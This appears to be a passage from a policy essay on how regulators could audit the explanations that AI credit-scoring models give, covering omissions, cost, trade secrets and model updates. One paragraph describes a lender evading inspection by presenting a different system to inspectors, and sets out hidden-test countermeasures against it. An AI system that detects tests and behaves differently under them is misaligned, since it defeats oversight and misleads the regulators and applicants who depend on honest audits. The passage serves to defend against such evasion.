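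A cruder method is to mention everything. An inspector can't fault "We considered your income, address, employment and other details" for omitting the postcode, because the address includes it. But the explanation would fail the test for idle reasons if the inspector checked each factor it named and found that some had no effect. Regulators should therefore score omissions and idle reasons together, since a lender can easily improve one score by making the other worse.

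A lender could also use a trick like the wrapper that defeated LIME, and show the inspector a different system from the one its customers face. The regulator's best protection is to build its test from real applications. It could run a random sample of past applications through the system it has been given and check that the decisions match the log. It could also mix altered forms with unaltered ones so that neither the lender nor the model can easily detect the tests, and keep secret some of the factors it plans to change until the lender can no longer modify its system. A determined lender could still deceive the inspector, but doing so would be harder and would leave more evidence.

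### Cost, trade secrets and updates

Lenders might object to paying for such tests. Most of the expense would be for staff, who have to choose the factors, make the altered forms believable and examine the failures. The test above also needs 100 runs for each case, or 30,000 runs for 300 cases. If each case cost about as much as a CHIVE investigation, the computing would come to a few hundred dollars, though prices for the largest models could be several times higher. For small lenders, a regulator could test the vendor's product once and then run a shorter test at each lender, because instructions and approval thresholds may differ between them.

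Vendors often object that testing would expose trade secrets, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may refuse to explain their models for this reason. The objection is weak against a test that uses only outputs, since the regulator learns no more about the model's design than a customer could by submitting many applications. It is stronger against tests that use activations or weights. In C-203/22, the CJEU dealt with a similar conflict by requiring the company to show the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides what the applicant may see. A regulator could inspect a model's internals under the same kind of confidentiality and publish only its findings. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and prohibits a firm from considering a third-party model fit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

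Updates are the most serious of the three objections. A result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next, and vendors may change models often. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model under existing rules. But under OSFI's guideline, modifications to a model's algorithms or parameters and significant changes in its data should prompt a new review. A change to the lender's written instructions to the model should count as well, because a single added sentence can alter its decisions.

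The practical answer is to automate the test and record which model version each result applies to. After every update, the lender could rerun the same cases and report any that newly fail, while the regulator kept a separate set that the vendor had never seen. Someone also has to preserve the old versions, because an applicant may contest a refusal months later, after the vendor has replaced the model that made the decision. Testing how the new model responds when her postcode is changed can't show why the old one turned her down. Lenders' contracts could require the vendor to keep each version available for as long as applicants can bring a claim.
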